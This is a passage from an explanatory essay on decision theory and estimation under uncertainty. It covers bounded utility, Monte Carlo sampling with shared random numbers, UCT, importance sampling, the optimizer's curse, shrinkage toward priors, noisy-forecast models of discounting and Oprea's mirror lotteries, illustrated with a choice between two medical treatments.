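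The drawback is that very large differences in value count for little. An agent who used the cube root of value would prefer one happy life for certain to a 9 percent chance of a thousand happy lives and a 91 percent chance of none. Strict limits have stranger effects when an outcome is near the lower limit. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent a day of happiness on heads and everyone else a trillion days of torture on tails. If that much torture is already close to the lower limit, the agent might accept endless torture on tails in return for a second happy day on heads.

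Another remedy is to treat all probabilities below some threshold as zero. This is close to what people do in ordinary life, but it conflicts with partition invariance. Any future life described in enough detail has a probability below one in a million, so an agent who applied the rule to complete lives would ignore all of them. To avoid this, the agent has to group lives first, and its choice may then depend on the grouping. Small risks also add up, so someone who ignores a one in a million risk of death each day for 50 years ignores a total risk of 1.8 percent.

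An agent could instead assign exactly zero probability to the troublesome hypotheses, which avoids the need for a threshold. But ordinary updating never raises a probability of zero, so the agent could not learn that one of them was true.

The last remedy keeps expected utility wherever it is defined and extends it to gambles where it is not. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, in the version Wilkinson uses, compares the worst outcomes of the two options, then the next worst, and so on up to the best, and averages the differences. By this measure, the two cereals are equally good, and saving the child is better. However, the theory cannot compare options that give humanity different chances of surviving. Easwaran proposed using the value that the average payoff would approach if the gamble were repeated many times. This works for the Pasadena game, but in Wilkinson's model the average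 never approaches a single value.

Wilkinson therefore uses invariant value theory, which leaves out the same small probability at the best and worst ends of a gamble and averages the rest. The gamble's value is the limit of this average as the omitted probability shrinks to zero. If the gamble is symmetric around zero, its value is zero because the two ends balance. Wilkinson applies the same method to the differences between two options and can then rank them in every case described above, including those that change the chance of survival.

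Wilkinson argues that cutting both ends equally is not arbitrary, because it is the only way to give every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. The theory violates independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third option C is better than a coin toss between B and C.

The larger problem is that if the future is more likely to be good than bad in Wilkinson's model, the theory ranks any increase in humanity's chance of reaching it, however slight, above any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson calls the implications radical and expects any faithful extension of expected value theory to share them. The agent can rank their options, but the ranking depends entirely on the most distant and improbable futures, which they know least about.

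Bounded utility seems the best of the three remedies for an agent with limited time, because it restores the p × B limit, which shows when it is safe to ignore an improbable life. An agent that uses a threshold assumes this is safe without checking the stakes. Medical decisions rarely need any of these remedies if the patient cares only about their own quality-adjusted years, since the length of a human life already limits how many there can be.

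## Estimating the average from a sample of lives

The agent can estimate the average by drawing some future lives at random according to their probabilities, adding up the utility in each, and taking the mean. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation. It leaves out nearly every life, but because the sample is random, the omitted lives are on average no better or worse than the sampled ones. Horizons and thresholds leave out particular kinds of lives, such as long ones, which can bias the comparison between options.

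### Drawing lives one at a time

To simulate the life of a patient who stays, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each year. A well patient remains well if the number is below 0.6, becomes disabled if it is between 0.6 and 0.8, and dies if it is higher. A disabled patient survives the year if the number is below 0.6. If the numbers are 0.31, 0.52, 0.62, 0.12, 0.45 and 0.88, the patient has two well years and three disabled ones and dies in the sixth, for a utility of 4.1. Sonnenberg and Beck suggest simulating on the order of 10,000 such lives and averaging their utilities.

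The error of this average depends on how much the lives vary. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. When draws are independent, their variances add up, so the total utility of n simulated lives has variance nσ². The mean is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the mean, called its standard error, is therefore

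σ / √n.

For staying, the variance is 3.75 for the number of well years and 3.44 for the number of disabled years. The two numbers are independent, and a disabled year counts as 0.7, so σ² = 3.75 + 0.49 × 3.44 = 5.43 and σ = 2.33. With 10,000 simulated lives, the standard error is 0.023 of a year, or about nine days. The estimate will be within one standard error of 2.375 about two times in three. Reducing the standard error to a tenth would take 100 times as many lives.

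The formula for the standard error does not include the number of possible lives. If patients could recover and relapse, there would be two billion possible lives over 30 years, and 10,000 simulated lives would cover at most 0.0005 percent of them. The standard error would still be 0.023 if the lives varied as much as they do here.

Sampling also doesn't need either of the assumptions behind the year-by-year recursion. Each simulated patient has a complete history, so the computer can make the risk of death depend on how long the patient has been disabled, without adding states. If the patient's utility is the square root of their total quality-adjusted years, the computer takes the square root for each life before averaging.

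Sampling has two limits. If utilities are unbounded, their standard deviation σ may be infinite and the sample mean may never settle, as in Wilkinson's model of humanity's future. Dagum and Luby proved that sampling is also hard when the agent has evidence to take into account. For example, the simplest way to account for a patient's symptoms is to simulate people from the start and discard everyone who doesn't develop those symptoms. If one person in a million develops them, the agent must simulate about a million people for each one it keeps.

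### Using the same luck for both options

The two treatments are hard to tell apart by sampling because their values are so close. The standard deviation for the operation is 2.64. If we simulate n lives for each option, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(2.33² + 2.64²) / √n = 3.52 / √n.

With 100 sampled lives for each option, the standard error of the difference between the two estimated averages is 0.35, about four times the operation's true lead of 0.084. The operation then comes out ahead only about 59 percent of the time. It takes about 4,800 lives each to get the ranking right 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 each to get it right 99 percent of the time.

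Much of this error comes from one option's simulated patients being luckier than the other's. We can remove most of it by using the same random numbers for both. For example, if we reuse the six numbers above for a patient who has survived the operation, the third number, 0.62, is below 0.65, so the patient stays well. With the same number, a patient who doesn't have the operation becomes disabled. The patient who had the operation has five well years and dies in the sixth. The operation gains 0.9 of a year in this pair of lives, entirely because of its better odds.

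The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. If we use a separate random number for death in surgery and share the others, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 3.52 to 1.49. In three out of four pairs, the two lives have the same utility.

Over half of the remaining variance comes from deaths in surgery. We already know that one patient in ten dies this way, so we can simulate only patients who survive the operation and multiply their average by 0.9. This reduces the standard deviation to 0.96.

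| Lives simulated for each option | Separate draws | Shared draws | Shared draws, with the surgical risk calculated exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 59% | 71% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Needed for 95% | 4,800 | 850 | 350 |

The percentages are the approximate chances that the operation does better. Sharing draws works here because a low number means a good outcome under both options. If low numbers meant recovery under one option and death under the other, sharing them would make the comparison worse.

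### When the patient can choose again

So far each simulated patient has followed a fixed plan. If a well patient can have the operation in any year, the simulation also needs a way to decide what the patient will do in later years.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, solved this by sampling again at every later choice. Their algorithm only needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and the utility gained. It works as follows:

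1. From the present state, simulate each available action C times, which gives C possible next states for each action.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Working back up, apply Bellman's recursion, with the discounted average over the C simulated next states in place of the exact average.
5. Take the action with the highest value at the top.

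The algorithm only needs the average value of the states that could come next. A small sample can estimate that average well even if there are infinitely many such states and the sample gives a very poor picture of which ones are possible. Kearns and colleagues proved that, with suitable C and H, an agent who plans this way at every step does almost as well as one with the best possible plan. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states.

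However, the tree grows exponentially with its depth. With k actions, C draws for each action and a depth of H, the bottom level has (kC)^H states. For two actions, ten draws for each and ten years, that is 20^10, or about ten trillion. Guaranteeing a plan within 0.1 of the best requires far more. If there are two actions, each year is worth between −1 and 1, and each year counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, the formulas require a tree 39 steps deep with about 42 billion draws for each action at every state. The total number of draws has more than 400 digits.

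Discounting makes errors deep in the tree less important, so the algorithm can draw fewer samples there. One such scheme reduces the running time to roughly its square root. The algorithm can also merge identical states at the same depth. If a patient is always in one of a few conditions, the algorithm then needs only a few states per year, though Bellman's recursion would be easier in that case.

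No algorithm that has only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues imagined an agent who turns left or right H times and so reaches one of 2^H endpoints, which is over a billion when H is 30. Only one endpoint, chosen at random, has a reward. Nothing along the way reveals which one, so the agent has to try a large share of the endpoints to have a good chance of finding it.

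Real decisions usually give more hints than this. An agent can also settle for the best plan of some simple kind, such as "have the operation after n years if still well". Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, aim to choose a nearly best strategy from a restricted class, even if the agent can't see the current state. They can test many strategies on the same simulated lives, much as the same random numbers were used for both treatments. If the class is not too complex, the work again doesn't depend on the number of states. The chosen strategy may be much worse than one outside the class.

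### Simulating the promising actions more often

Sparse sampling gives every action the same number of draws, however bad it looks. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which concentrates its draws on actions that have done well so far. It became the core of MoGo, a successful program for the board game Go.

UCT builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows the tree down, choosing an action at each state. When it reaches a state with a branch missing from the tree, it adds that branch and finishes the simulated life with quick, often random, choices. It then includes the result in the average for every action it took on the way down.

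Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, give the rule for choosing actions within the tree. If UCT has simulated a state N times and a particular action n of those times, the action's score is

average result + c × √(2 ln N / n),

where c is a positive constant that the programmer sets by experiment. UCT simulates the action with the highest score. Suppose c is 1, and UCT has simulated staying 80 times with an average of 2.4 and the operation 20 times with an average of 2.2. Staying scores 2.4 + 0.34 = 2.74 and the operation 2.2 + 0.68 = 2.88, so UCT simulates the operation next. The added term grows slowly for an action that UCT neglects, so it eventually tries every action again.

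Because of this, UCT's estimates approach the true values as the number of simulations grows without limit, even though the early simulations used poor choices. This gives little information about how accurate the estimates are after any particular number of simulations. The hidden reward is as hard for UCT to find as it is for any other planner that only has a simulator.

UCT can also do much worse than a systematic search. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos described a series of decisions in which stopping immediately gives a high reward, stopping later gives less and less, and continuing to the end gives the highest reward of all. The early results keep steering UCT away from the end, so the number of simulations it needs to find the highest reward can exceed e^(e^(e^...)), with almost as many levels as there are decisions.

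Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace part of the trouble to the origin of UCT's rule in bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines and loses money on every bad pull. The gambler therefore has a good reason to avoid machines that have paid badly. A planner loses only computing time when a simulated patient dies, so UCT avoids actions with low estimates more than it should. UCT also has no rule for when to stop simulating and act.

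In the example of the two treatments, a simulated operation gives no quality-adjusted years with probability 0.2575, so the first three all give none about 1.7 percent of the time. If c is 1 and the average for staying is close to its true value, UCT will then avoid a fourth simulated operation until it has run about 6,800 simulations in total. With c at 2, it would try again after about 50, but it would also waste more simulations on bad options. Hay and colleagues designed rules that choose simulations by their expected effect on the final decision. These rules did better than the bandit rules in one-off choices and in Go.

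### Rare lives that matter

Ordinary sampling works badly when a rare outcome decides the matter. Suppose a drug relieves a minor complaint, which is worth 0.02 of a quality-adjusted year, but one patient in 1,000 dies of it and loses 30 years. Its expected utility is

0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × (−30) = −0.01,

so the patient should refuse it. But a sample of 100 simulated patients contains no deaths 90 percent of the time, and the drug then looks harmless. In the other 10 percent, the sample makes the drug look far more dangerous than it is.

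Importance sampling draws the important outcomes more often than they would really happen, then reduces their weight to compensate. Let Q(L) be the probability with which we choose to draw a life. As long as Q(L) is above zero for every life that contributes to the average,

Σ P(L) × U(L) = Σ Q(L) × [P(L) / Q(L)] × U(L).

We can draw lives from Q, multiply the utility of each by P(L) / Q(L), and take the mean. For the drug, suppose we draw a death half the time. Each death gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and contributes −0.06 to the sum. Each survivor gets a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 and contributes 0.04. The average is still −0.01, but the standard deviation of a single draw falls from 0.95 to 0.05. A sample of 100 now gives the right answer 98 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

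If every utility is positive, sampling from Q(L) = P(L) × U(L) / EU removes the error completely. Every draw then contributes exactly EU, so one is enough. But we can't calculate these probabilities without knowing EU, which is what we are trying to estimate. In practice, an analyst has to guess which lives matter most to the average. If the guess makes an important life rarer in the sample than it is under P, its weight becomes very large and the estimate gets worse.

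### Why extreme events come to mind

People who imagine the consequences of a choice are also sampling, and they seem to imagine disasters and triumphs more often than their probabilities warrant. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, argue that this tendency, which psychologists usually treat as a bias, may be a good use of limited time.

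One example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Playing has a 5/6 chance of a thrill with utility 1 and a 1/6 chance of death, with utility −1 billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would need to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse at least 99.99 percent of the time. If the probability of death were one in a million, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of including it.

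Lieder and colleagues work out which Q gives the least error when a person has time for only a few draws. This Q is approximately proportional to P(L) × |U(L) − EU|, so outcomes far from the average come up more often. The person doesn't know EU, so they replace it with a rough reference point, such as the average result of similar past choices, or zero. Lieder and colleagues call this method utility-weighted sampling. A single draw in Russian roulette is then almost certain to be death, so the person refuses to play.

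In the model, a person choosing between two options compares them under the same imagined event, as we did with shared random numbers. Someone deciding between a shirt and a jacket for a hike, for example, imagines the weather once and compares how they would fare in each. The probability of imagining an event is proportional to its real probability times the size of the difference between the two options' payoffs. The person then counts how many of the imagined events favour each option. Suppose a ticket has a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and otherwise loses $1, and the alternative is $1 for certain. Winning gets a score of 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 and losing gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Winning therefore comes to mind 84 percent of the time, so even someone who imagines only one outcome will usually take the ticket, which is worth $9 on average.

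The method would work surprisingly well for the two treatments. With shared random numbers, the pairs of lives in which the operation is better add 0.9 × 0.357 = 0.321 to the expected difference, and those in which it is worse subtract 0.1 × 2.375 = 0.238. The operation is therefore better in a single utility-weighted pair with probability 0.321 / (0.321 + 0.238), or 57 percent. That is almost as good as simulating 100 ordinary lives for each option. About 120 such pairs would give the right answer 95 percent of the time.

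To draw pairs of lives in proportion to how much they differ, the patient would seemingly have to evaluate all the lives first. Lieder and colleagues propose that memory avoids this problem because each experience leaves a trace whose strength depends on how extreme it was, so recalling past outcomes produces a utility-weighted sample. That is plausible for a gambler who has played hundreds of times, but the patient has no memories of the operation to recall.

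To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They analyzed the answers of the 78 people who passed attention checks. People tended to overestimate the frequency of extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between an event's average extremity rating and its average overestimation. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 but slightly underestimated that of headaches.

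This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess too high when it is small and too low when it is large, which could explain why they overestimate murders, which are rare, and underestimate headaches, which are common. News coverage could also explain some of the pattern, since an earlier study found that people overestimate causes of death that get more coverage. The correlation across individual judgements was only 0.14. Lieder and colleagues cite better evidence from experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often.

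Other experiments seem to show the opposite. People who learn about a gamble by trying it often choose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warrant, apparently because they try it only a few times and may never see the rare outcome. Both findings can be true, since people can't exaggerate the memory of an event they have never encountered. Lieder and colleagues report that their model predicts such choices about as well as the best existing models. But utility-weighted memory gives no protection against a disaster that hasn't happened yet, where it would be most useful.

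### One sample may be enough

Even without any weighting, people often seem to rely on very few samples. In one study, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The typical answer was close to the best prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as actual baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one cake. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether relying on so few samples could be sensible.

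They considered an agent choosing between two actions, one of which is correct in each possible situation. The better action is correct with probability p, but the agent doesn't know p and can only draw possible situations and see which action is correct in each. It draws k situations and takes the action that is correct in most of them. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the average results are as follows.

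| Samples drawn | Chance of a correct action |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

A single sample gives two thirds of the possible improvement. When p is close to 0.5, no number of samples helps much, and when p is close to 1, the first sample almost always shows the better action.

Samples also take time that the agent could use for further decisions. Suppose a correct action earns $1, a wrong one costs nothing, and drawing a sample takes one second, as does acting. In 100 seconds the agent can make 100 random guesses and expect to earn $50. If it draws one sample before each decision, it makes only 50 decisions and expects about $33. Drawing a sample becomes worthwhile once acting takes more than three times as long as sampling. If a wrong action costs $1, random guessing earns nothing on average, and Vul and colleagues find that one sample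 is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. More samples are worth drawing if each takes very little time or if there are many options. In their calculations, which covered up to 32 options, the best number of samples reached 75.

They also looked at 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. People behaved as if they drew more samples when more money depended on the guess (correlation 0.61). This supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the stakes, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

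The result assumes that every correct action is worth the same. Someone who decided by imagining one round of Russian roulette, with the outcome drawn according to its probability, would choose to play five times out of six. The result also assumes that the agent can draw situations with the right probabilities. The time saved is valuable because the agent faces a long series of similar decisions, but the patient chooses between the two treatments only once. A single pair of simulated lives with shared draws, and ties settled by a coin toss, would favour the operation just 54 percent of the time.

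### Living through the samples

A computer can simulate thousands of lives in less than a second, but someone who learns by trial and error has to live through every year of the sample. The economists Allen and Carroll (2001) were pessimistic about whether people could learn how much to save this way, but Yildizoglu, Senegas and colleagues (2014) question their conclusion.

The imaginary consumer in that work earns 1 in an average year, but one year in five brings 0.7 and another one in five brings 1.3. The consumer can save but can't borrow, and discounts each year by 5 percent. The exact solution is a curve that takes a computer to find, but a simple rule does almost as well. The consumer chooses a target for the money on hand, including this year's income, then spends an average year's income plus a fixed fraction of anything above the target, or minus the same fraction of any shortfall.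 A perfectly rational consumer would pay only 0.3 percent of an average year's income to avoid using the best rule of this kind forever.

Finding that rule is hard. The consumer tries 400 rules, each combining a target and a fraction. They live with each rule for a number of years, add up the discounted utility, and start again from the same savings. A rule counts as good if switching to it would cost less than 5 percent of a year's income, and 20 of the 400 rules are good. If the consumer tries each rule once for 50 years, or 20,000 years in total, they end up with a good one 24 to 32 percent of the time, depending on their initial savings. With 50 trials of each rule, or a million years, the figure rises to 68 to 76 percent, and reaching 85 percent or more takes four million years.

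The reason is the same as with the two treatments. Many rules differ only slightly in value, while a few good or bad years at the start of a trial can change its total a lot. Even a better search that compared only four rules would take 10,000 years if it ran 50 trials of 50 years for each rule. A computer could also remove much of the effect of luck by testing every rule on the same sequence of incomes, but a person can't repeat the same years with a different rule.

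In simulations by Yildizoglu and colleagues, neither imitation nor simple adaptation led to satisfactory saving, even though imitation lets people draw on the experience of others, and a million people can gather a million years of experience in one year. Consumers did much better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they revised as they went along. Such a model lets people try out a rule in imagination before they live by it, although what they learn can only be as good as the model.

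## How estimation errors change the choice

A patient choosing between the two treatments only needs to know which is better, so an error in the estimates matters only if it changes which treatment has the higher estimate.

### Harmless errors and a limit on the harm

If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. An error that affects the options by different amounts can also leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the patient counts a disabled year as 0.5 of a well one when it should be 0.7. This lowers the estimate for staying by 0.25 and the estimate for the operation by 0.225, so the gap changes by only 0.025. The operation has the higher estimate with any quality weight from 0 to 1. An error about the surgery is more likely to change the choice because it affects only one option. A patient who believes that 14 percent of patients die in the operation, when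 the true figure is 10 percent, will wrongly decline it.

We can also limit the damage without knowing which way the errors go. Suppose every estimate is within e of the option's true expected utility, and the agent chooses the option with the highest estimate. Then

EU(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − e ≥ estimate(best) − e ≥ EU(best) − 2e.

The middle step holds because the agent would otherwise have chosen the best option. So the agent loses at most 2e, and it loses that much only if its estimate is e too high for the chosen option and e too low for the best one. The two treatments differ in value by 0.084, so estimates within 0.042 of the truth guarantee the right choice.

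The easiest mistakes to make often lose little, because they involve options of similar value. With 100 separately simulated lives for each treatment, the patient picks the worse one about 41 percent of the time. Each mistake loses 0.084 of a year, so the average loss per choice is 0.034 of a year, or about 12 days.

### Small errors in repeated choices

The limit is much weaker for an agent who chooses every year and relies on stored values for the states that may come next. Suppose each stored value is within e of the exact one, and each year counts g times as much as the year before. The stored values only apply from next year on, so the agent's estimate for each action is wrong by at most ge, and this year's choice costs at most 2ge. But the agent may make a similar mistake next year. If L is the most the agent can lose in total, starting from any state, then

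L ≤ 2ge + gL, and therefore L ≤ 2ge / (1 − g).

With g = 0.97, this is almost 65 times e.

Losses of this size can occur. For example, a patient has a complaint that takes away 0.19 quality-adjusted years every year, and a free, painless treatment would end it at once. The exact values of life with and without the complaint are equal, because the treatment will still be available next year. But the patient's stored value is 0.1 too high for life with the complaint and 0.1 too low for life without it, so keeping the complaint appears to be worth 0.2 more. Waiting a year loses 0.19 but appears to gain 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.194 after discounting, so the patient waits. The same calculation applies every year, so the patient never takes the treatment, and two errors of 0.1 lead to a total loss of 0.19 / 0.03, or about 6.3 quality-adjusted years.

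A real patient might eventually notice that life with the complaint was worse than expected and correct the stored value. An agent can also look further ahead before using stored values. Looking H years ahead reduces the limit to 2g^H × e / (1 − g). Looking ten years ahead instead of one lowers the limit by 87 percent if g is 0.8, but by only 24 percent if g is 0.97.

### The optimizer's curse

These are limits on how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. The agent may also want to know how good the chosen option is, but its estimate is a misleading guide to that. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when agents always take the option with the highest estimate, its value falls short of that estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come top when its estimate is too high.

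Suppose three options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference between two estimates has standard deviation √2 × σ, and its average size is √(2/π) times that, or 2σ/√π ≈ 1.128σ. The distances between the three pairs add up to twice the distance from lowest to highest, because the distances on either side of the middle estimate add up to the full distance. The highest estimate is therefore 3 × 1.128σ / 2 ≈ 1.693σ above the lowest on average. By symmetry, half of this average distance lies above the true value, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth about 0.85σ less than estimated.

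If all options are equally valuable and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.56σ when there are two options and 1.54σ when there are ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, while its true value is no higher. So the winner's error is at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

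The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22σ to 0.54σ in 2007. With that spacing, the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

Of two options, the one with the higher estimate is overestimated by an average of s × φ(d / s), where s is the standard error of the difference between the estimates, d is the true gap and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With 100 separate simulated lives for each treatment, s is 0.352 and the average overestimate is 0.14 quality-adjusted years, which is more than the true gap of 0.084. The chosen treatment's estimate averages 2.56, which is higher than the exact value of either treatment, while its true value averages 2.42.

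Using the same random numbers for both treatments reduces the overestimate to 0.05, because the two estimates then share much of their error. Smith and Winkler expect shared errors to be common in practice. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it contains.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, emphasizes that the agent is too optimistic about the results but isn't making bad decisions. This optimism can, however, distort an earlier decision. Suppose the patient compares having the operation now with waiting a year and then choosing again if still well. The patient values next year's choice by simulating 100 lives for each treatment and taking the higher average. That average is typically 2.56, but the better treatment is worth only 2.459. Waiting appears to be worth 0.6 × (1 + 2.56) + 0.2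 × 1.75 = 2.49 on average, although it is worth at most 2.425. An unbiased estimate for operating now averages 2.459, so waiting looks better. Noisy calculations thus favour options that leave more choices for later.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

The standard correction is to move each estimate toward what the agent would have expected before doing the calculation. Suppose the true values of options of this kind have mean m and variance τ², and the estimate has an independent error with variance σ². The agent keeps only a fraction w of the estimate's distance from m. If the true value is x above m and the error is ε, the corrected estimate is wrong by w(x + ε) − x. Its average squared error is

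(1 − w)² × τ² + w² × σ²,

which is smallest when w = τ² / (τ² + σ²). A noisier estimate therefore moves further toward the mean. When both distributions are normal, this is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

Smith and Winkler show that the correction removes the curse if the prior is right. A Bayesian estimate based on the right prior already accounts for everything in the data, including which option ranked highest, so choosing that option doesn't make its estimate too optimistic.

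If the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinking doesn't change their order, but it can if one estimate is noisier. Suppose the doctor estimates the operation's value at 2.46 from the records of thousands of patients, with a standard error of 0.02, and a new drug's value at 2.70 from a trial of 25 patients, with a standard error of 0.5. The doctor believes that treatments for this condition average 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weight on the drug's estimate, w, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25) = 0.14, so the estimate falls to 2.44. The operation's estimate stays at about 2.46, so the operation becomes the better choice.

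This answer depends on the prior. If the doctor thought that the values of treatments had a standard deviation of 0.5, the drug's estimated value would be 2.55 and the doctor would choose it. The prior mean may also be wrong. If new drugs of this type average 2.8, a doctor who shrinks toward 2.4 will reject the drug unless its trial average exceeds 2.83. The doctor would then reject a drug with a true value of 2.8 slightly more than half the time, even though it is much better than the operation.

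The shape of the prior matters most for extreme options. A commenter on Lukeprog's post about the optimizer's curse quotes Carl Shulman's objection that if someone assumes the effectiveness of charities follows a normal distribution, no evidence could convince them that a charity is 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile. If the average charity achieves nothing, such a charity is 128 standard deviations above the mean. Its prior probability has more than 3,500 zeros after the decimal point, so a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation of the evidence. Even in hindsight, the person could not believe that funding Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution had been that effective. A prior that gives extreme values more probability avoids this problem but protects less against exaggerated estimates.

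Another commenter asks where the prior should come from, since the person who made the estimates will probably produce it using the same methods. An organization that evaluates many similar options can calculate the prior's variance from its own estimates, because their variance is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. If 50 treatments have estimates with a variance of 0.10, and sampling error accounts for 0.06, the true values have a variance of about 0.04. Gelman and two colleagues used a method of this kind for decision trees in 2007. A patient with only two estimates can't do this and has to get a prior from someone else.

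### Noisy forecasts that look like impatience

Shrinking may also explain why people appear to care less about the distant future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models a patient agent, for whom a given amount of utility matters equally whenever it comes. But the agent doesn't know how good a future event will be. Imagining the event produces an estimate s = u + ε, where u is the true utility and ε is an error with mean zero. The agent then shrinks this estimate toward μ, the average utility of such events.

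More distant events are harder to imagine. Suppose the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, as it would if each further month added an independent error of the same size. Write it as σ_ε² × t, and let σ_u² be the variance of the true utilities. The fraction of the estimate that the agent keeps is

D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε² × t) = 1 / (1 + at), where a = σ_ε² / σ_u².

If μ is zero, the agent values an event at D(t) × u on average. An observer who knew u would think the agent was discounting the future by 1 / (1 + at), which economists call hyperbolic discounting.

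Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its preference as rewards get closer. With a = 0.1 per month, a reward of 10 now looks better on average than a reward of 15 in ten months, which looks like 7.5. If we delay both by 30 months, they look like 2.5 and 3, so the later reward looks better. The preference reverses here because the agent sees the earlier reward more clearly as it approaches, though economists often treat such reversals as a failure of self-control.

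Gabaix and Laibson compare this to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving lowers the driver's utility by 2 and hitting the pothole would lower it by 4, but most potholes lower it by about 1. If the error variance is nine times the variance among potholes, the driver's average estimate of the effect of hitting this one is −1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3. That is a smaller loss than swerving, so the driver doesn't swerve. The cause is the estimation error rather than too little concern for the future.

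The same thing could happen with the two treatments, because the operation's advantage comes in later years. Suppose the patient expects no difference between the treatments before imagining them, and then multiplies the difference they imagine t years ahead by 1 / (1 + at). If a is above about 0.45, the patient will on average prefer to stay, even though they value every year equally.

The model predicts that people will be more patient when they can forecast better, whether because of intelligence, experience or more time to think. It also predicts that people will be patient in some areas of life and impatient in others, and that they won't pay to restrict their own future choices. Gabaix and Laibson cite findings that fit each prediction. Monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. People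 who had to wait an hour before dividing unpleasant work between now and later chose more patiently. Most experiments that offered people ways to commit themselves found little willingness to pay for them.

Most of these findings have other explanations. An hour's wait might help people resist temptation instead of improving their forecasts, and people who don't realize they lack self-control wouldn't pay for commitment either.

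Chen's undergraduate thesis, *Cognitive Load and Discounting* (2021), tested the model more directly with about 200 people online. They chose between gaining $2 now and gaining between $1.25 and $3 in a month, and between similar losses. Half of them did harder mental tasks at the same time, which should make their forecasts noisier. As predicted, this group took the early gain more often. Noise should also make future losses look smaller, so the group should have postponed losses more often, but the difference was small and did not confirm this. The harder tasks may not have been hard enough, since people still got about 83 percent of them right, compared with 90 percent of the easier ones.

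The model also predicts that if μ is above zero, a pleasant but below-average event should look better the further away it is. With μ = 1 and a = 0.1, an event worth 0.5 appears to be worth 0.75 from ten months away. Testing this prediction would better distinguish the model from real impatience.

### Risk attitudes without risk

If people shrink difficult estimates toward a middle value, they will also seem to have strange attitudes to risk. Suppose someone moves the value of every gamble on $25 a fifth of the way toward $12.50. A 10 percent chance of winning pays $2.50 on average, but they will value it at $4.50. A 90 percent chance pays $22.50 on average, but they will value it at $20.50. They appear to like risk when winning is unlikely and dislike it when winning is likely. The pattern reverses for losses. Psychologists call this combination the fourfold pattern, one of the main findings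 behind prospect theory.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the pattern appears without risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain in this example. They chose between the boxes and sure amounts that rose in steps of $1, and the point where they switched showed how much they valued the boxes. Two further tasks measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. In the main experiment, 184 participants valued 12 sets of boxes in both versions.

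A mirror has only one correct value, yet participants misvalued mirrors much as they misvalued lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who showed these patterns most in mirrors also tended to show them most in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic was probably not the cause. Among students playing for five times as much money, the relative strength in mirrors fell to 82 percent for the fourfold pattern and 54 percent for loss aversion. Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

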